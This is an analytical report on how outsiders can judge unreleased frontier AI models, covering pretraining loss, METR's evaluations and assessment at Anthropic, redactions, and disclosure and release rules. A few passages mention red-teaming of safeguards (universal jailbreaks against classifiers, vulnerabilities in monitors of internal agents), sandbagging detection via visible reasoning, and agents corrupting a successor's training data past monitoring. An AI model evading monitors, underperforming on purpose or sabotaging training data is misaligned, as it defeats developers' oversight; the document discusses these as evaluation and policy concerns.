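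In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and under five months at the later one. They left the internal model out of the calculation, so the acceleration doesn't depend on a model that outsiders can't use.

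The size of the change is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing text differently changes the average loss per token, and the record may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had little held-out text. The chart plots models by release date, so the curve would look steeper if OpenAI had begun releasing models sooner after training them.

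A larger problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by more than 24 points over that time, mostly because of reasoning and other post-training.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's loss curve and a set of comparisons. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

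| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best AECI. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their AECI scores are 15.5 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

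Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can alter the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. The third is to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to loss. Kaplan expects a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (the post, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). This objection is about policy and doesn't affect how well loss measures an existing model.

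Open-weight models offer a rough check on the first objection, because anyone can measure their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily carries over to closed models, but it is still independent evidence that much progress doesn't show up in loss.

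Each company also tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.75 at OpenAI would not be comparable to a loss of 0.75 at Anthropic. Readers of Kaplan's post can compare how fast the curves fall, but not their levels. To rank the companies, someone would have to test their models on the same unseen text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Loss is therefore useful mainly for comparing one company's models with each other. OpenAI's record is good evidence that its unreleased model predicts code better than GPT-6.2 Astra did after pretraining. If OpenAI trains the unreleased model further with methods at least as good as before, the finished model will probably be more capable. Outsiders can't tell from the record whether it is ahead of Anthropic's or Google's models.

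### The Axios report of November 2026

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates contributed to the report. They said many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

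The claim that the internal models are "far more powerful" than the public ones comes without a model name, a test, a score or the date of the comparison, so outsiders have little to judge it by. It could mean a large lead in mathematics or a lead in every kind of work. The public models might also have been tested with their safeguards on, and the internal ones with more computing power for each question.

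Two dozen sources aren't two dozen independent tests, either, because some may have used the models while others heard about the same demonstration from colleagues. The people most willing to talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than average, and some of them want development to slow down. Others may own shares that would rise on talk of secret breakthroughs. Anonymity lets people reveal things they could be fired for revealing, but it prevents readers from judging these motives.

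In their quoted replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having stronger unreleased models or said how large the gap is. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Better evidence supports part of the report. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, and four days earlier Alpöge had announced the Riemann proof, which was made with an unreleased Claude. Mills also attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. The victim of an intrusion can examine the records it leaves, but those records measure hacking ability only under the conditions of that attack.

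Both companies therefore very likely had better models in-house in late November than the ones they were selling, but how much better is unknown. A single score for a named internal model, on a test also run on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra with the same harness, would be better evidence of the size of the gap than another two dozen anonymous sources.

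## Judging an unreleased model through evaluators with inside access

Developers sometimes invite outside evaluators to test a model before its release, or to work inside the company for weeks. These evaluators can get the named, dated scores that the Axios report lacked. But the developer decides what they see and, usually, how much of it they may publish.

### What invited evaluators get

A paying customer tests the finished product, while an invited evaluator may also get earlier snapshots of the model, its visible reasoning, the developer's own test scores and interviews with staff.

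Evaluators can test an early snapshot of a model before its launch. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which was at the limit of what METR's method could measure. However, the developer may keep training the model after the snapshot, so the results may not apply to the released version.

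Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working through a problem. Developers often hide this text from customers or shorten it. Reading it can help an evaluator tell whether a wrong answer came about because the model misread the instructions, ran out of budget or deliberately underperformed. A customer who sees only the answer can't easily tell these apart.

Internal scores cover far more tests than an evaluator could run in a few days, and staff can explain how they use the model in their own research. But the developer supplies both, so they are less independent than a test the evaluator runs.

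Some evaluators examine the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways to bypass them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

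### METR's evaluations of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

METR evaluated three successive Mythos models before their release, and Anthropic gave METR more information after the first evaluation. METR mainly assessed whether each model could automate or greatly speed up AI research, not whether it was the best model in the world.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary published | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
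| Access | API and a little information from Anthropic | API with visible reasoning for ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | API, a questionnaire and a researcher interview |
| METR's own tests | 38 of its hardest software tasks and an open-ended research task | A few tests of AI research, open-ended research and conceptual reasoning | Included a contest in training a small language model |
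| Main finding | Roughly on trend, and probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks | Consistent with Anthropic's view that the effect on AI research was on trend | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but probably unable to fully automate AI research |
| Anthropic's right to edit | Not mentioned | Could review and edit METR's draft | Could review and edit METR's draft |

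METR (2026) chose its 38 tasks for Mythos 5 to try to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model generally beat the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. It also misread subtle instructions at times and chose poor measures of success on the open-ended task. METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit and that it would need more hard tasks to find one. Even with inside access, an evaluator can't find a model's upper limit without sufficiently difficult tasks.

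METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't run a frontier research project for weeks. It based this on all the available evidence, including the mistakes it saw the model make, the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a set of tasks the model clearly failed would be.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic reported in the system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. The two assessments shared much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be. If some of the 212 scores were too low, both assessments would probably have been wrong in the same direction.

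METR relied more on its own testing when it evaluated Mythos 5.2. It based its main finding on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The task suits this purpose well because it is real AI research with a result that a computer can measure.

METR drafted the summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic could edit each draft, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator is unlikely to approve a statement it believes is false, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic softened a sentence or removed a doubt. The June summary has no note on editing, but Anthropic may still have had a say. These summaries are also narrow in scope. METR (2026) warned that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify that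 Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

On 23 September, METR, an independent evaluator, had evidence that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1, but the public didn't see that evidence until the launch on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out a much deeper study between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that comes to roughly half a year of one person's time. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly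 for data analysis.

The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR relied on company data and conversations with staff for this study, and neither asked for nor got the chance to use the unreleased models. However, METR had already tested one of them, a version of Mythos 5.2, in September under the earlier arrangement. The assessment calls that version "Model 3 Early".

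METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

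When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be an error in the starting point. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

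In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks that reading fails once unreleased internal models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post with redrawn versions of METR's chart, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times as steep. Both readings involve some acceleration, but they differ on how much of the recent progress was a one-off.

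METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon.

News reports simplified the main conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure is about scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how those scores relate to broader real-world ability.

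The study also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it considered a speedup above twofold plausible. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

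Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of those July models, the unreleased "Model 2", scored 62.8% on an Anthropic test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the AECI, dprkay puts Model 2 less than two points above a public model of the same date. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work. If so, it was further ahead in AI research than in general ability, and a general index would understate its importance to the company.

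### Weighing a conclusion when the evidence is withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say which findings depended on redacted material.

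Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions, because they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. Cotra adds that published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, so companies can't easily get away with choosing friendly ones.

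The redacted November assessment requires both kinds of trust. METR acknowledges that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second team with the same data might have reached a different figure.

Some of the conclusions depend on the withheld evidence more than others. There is good public evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster than before, since even METR's lowest alternative estimate is above 1. There is much less public evidence for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports a finding that no bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers have little besides METR's word.

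METR's record is a reason to take its findings seriously. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few people and badly framed questions. An evaluator that publicly criticises the company that gives it access is less likely to be adjusting its findings to please that company.

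METR also disclosed reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A reader can roughly estimate how much METR's endorsement should raise their confidence in a claim. For example, a reader might start with even odds that the claim is true, and think METR would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. METR's endorsement then raises the odds to four to one, or an 80% probability. If the reader suspects that METR's dependence on access would raise the 20% to 40%, the odds are only two to one, or 67%. Published evidence would let the reader judge the claim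 directly instead of guessing how reliable the evaluator is.

### Measuring the gap between internal and public models

METR's chart lets readers estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. It places each internal snapshot at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the best internal and public scores for each day from late February 2026, when staff got an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got a snapshot called Model 4. The average gap was about 5 AECI points. Two variants of the calculation gave 4.5 and 5.4, and the 5.4 figure allows for the weeks when Fable 5 was offline.

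As with the open-weight gap, dividing the gap in points by the rate of progress converts it to time. dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, so 5 points is about nine weeks of progress (52 × 5 / 29). That rate is uncertain. If it is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, and 5 points would have taken about four months. METR's interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8 times, which gives a range of roughly six to eleven weeks at the recent rate.

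The choice of start date matters because the gap opened suddenly in late February, when staff had an early Mythos and the best public Claude model was Opus 4.6. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, almost exactly halfway through Brinton's period, so the average gaps before and after that date must add up to about 10 points. Someone who started counting in June would get only the second average.

| Average gap before 9 June | Average gap after 9 June | Weeks of progress if the count starts on 9 June |
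|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 9.0 |
| 6 points | 4 points | 7.2 |
| 7 points | 3 points | 5.4 |

The middle row is probably the closest. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, and the release of Opus 4.7 in mid-April would have reduced the gap to 4 or 5 points, so the average gap for the whole period before June is about 6 points. This is approximate, since the early snapshot may have scored less than the finished Mythos Preview and other internal models may have scored more. But it suggests that a June start would shorten the estimate from nine weeks to about seven.

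The end date, by contrast, probably lowered the average. Brinton stopped when Model 4 reached Anthropic's staff, so the average excludes October, when the public was still waiting for Fable 5.2 (released on 9 November). The period also ended two months before Axios reported "far more powerful" internal models, so an average of 5 points neither confirms nor refutes that report.

dprkay gets a much smaller figure from the same chart. Model 2 and Model 3 Early share their dates with public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points more, or about three weeks of progress. The two results are compatible because the gap isn't constant. It shrinks when the company releases a model and grows when staff get the next one. dprkay measured it on two dates when a public model had just arrived, whereas Brinton also counted the weeks of waiting in between.

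Informal estimates of the delay before release run from two to six weeks for an update and from one to three months for a new base model. Nine weeks of progress falls within the second range, but it measures a gap in ability rather than a delay in release. Staff had an early Mythos Preview about six weeks before it was announced to partners and about three and a half months before the public got any Mythos-class model. For Mythos 5.2, at least 47 days passed between METR's observations and the launch. Both delays before release are slightly longer than the informal estimates if Mythos Preview counts as a new base model and Mythos 5.2 as an update.

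Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow. If progress doubled to 58 points a year, a nine-week lead would equal 10 points instead of 5. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building safeguards, preparing cloud services and training the model to design slides. A company racing to improve its research models may decide this work isn't worth the time.

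None of these figures applies to OpenAI or Google, and the AECI can't show whether Anthropic's internal models were ahead of theirs.

### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees' and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

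A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with less access for other evaluators | Four organisations |
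| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Control over publication | No veto for METR's reports, but narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

Under Anthropic's terms, one evaluator is free to follow up on something unexpected. OpenAI's terms give more organisations a chance to disagree with one another, so it matters less if one of them is too friendly. But an agreed scope could exclude the newest model or the most important training records, and then outsiders might learn less from four reports than from one.

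The scope of the redactions will matter more than the promise not to veto reports. No one could veto the main conclusions of METR's November assessment either, yet readers didn't get to see most of the best evidence. Delays also make a capability score less useful. At Anthropic's recent pace, a two-month delay amounts to nearly 5 points, about as much as Brinton's whole gap.

METR now has agreements with both companies, so it may be able to compare their internal models in ways that neither company can. It would need common tests for the comparison and permission from both companies to publish the result.

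### Requiring companies to disclose internal capabilities

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers regularly publish basic facts about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models. The proposal includes public models, because a model can affect a company's research whether or not customers can buy it.

Their proposed disclosures cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The capability questions would help most in judging whether a secret model is at the frontier:

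- whether it belongs to the same family as a public model, for example as a fine-tuned or distilled version
- how it scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro
- what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal models
- where its abilities differ sharply from those of the public models, for example in hacking

The share of computing matters because a model can do more with more computing time per problem. A company that moved most of its capacity to one secret model would also show how much it valued that model.

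Companies could object that this would expose their plans. Disclosing a new model family might reveal a training run to competitors months before launch, and disclosing a large shift of computing to internal use might prompt them to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the details to auditors and regulators first, then publishing them after a short delay or as a summary. That protects secrets but leaves the public less informed, since a delayed score can show how large the gap usually is but not who leads today.

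Testing also takes time and equipment. Charnock and colleagues would require new scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They note that companies already run these benchmarks for public launches, and that Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public, so the extra work seems a weak objection. A better objection is that the best models may soon score close to the maximum on the suggested benchmarks, which would then need regular replacement.

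The companies would also be reporting their own figures. State laws already require confidential risk summaries, but these don't have to contain comparable scores. An invited evaluator could make the disclosures much more convincing by running one of the tests on both the internal model and the best public one.

### Requiring release before internal use

Patel proposes a stricter rule that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The rule amends a suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop a better one. Brinton's version has no waiting period but would also limit companies to publicly released models for internal AI research.

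Mythos 5 shows how much Patel's rule could change. Its public version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026, so Anthropic could not have used Mythos 5 to develop a successor until 7 September, which would have given outsiders three months to test Fable 5 first. If the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline didn't count, the date would have been 26 September. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

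Some people believe the best internal models are already too dangerous to release, because determined users would eventually get around the safeguards. Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards shouldn't trust the model with internal research either. If the company's monitoring can't catch a user trying to build a bioweapon, it may also miss AI agents that corrupt the training data of the next model.

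The reply is convincing about models that might act against their developer, but less so about misuse. A model that obeys everyone could be fairly safe when only a few thousand known employees use it, but dangerous when millions of strangers do. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards before release, which helps only if adequate safeguards are possible. If they aren't, the rule becomes a ban on using the model for AI research.

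A waiting period could also help competitors it doesn't cover. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, and Brinton thinks the United States could keep its lead over China under the milder version. But the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about three to ten months behind the best public closed models. A company could keep doing research with its older models during the 90 days, so it wouldn't lose the full three months each time, but it would probably lose some of its lead.

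Patel's rule might not let outsiders test how well a model does AI research, the ability most relevant to the rule's purpose. He accepts that the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that rivals couldn't use it in their own work. Fable 5 already had a safeguard of this kind. With such a safeguard, customers could measure the model's general ability, but only an evaluator with the unrestricted version could measure its ability to do AI research.

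The rule would also need to define "new model". Companies change their internal snapshots continually, and a company could claim that a much-improved snapshot was still the model it had released 90 days earlier. Outsiders couldn't check which snapshot the staff were using, so enforcement would depend on inspectors with access to the company's training records and usage logs.
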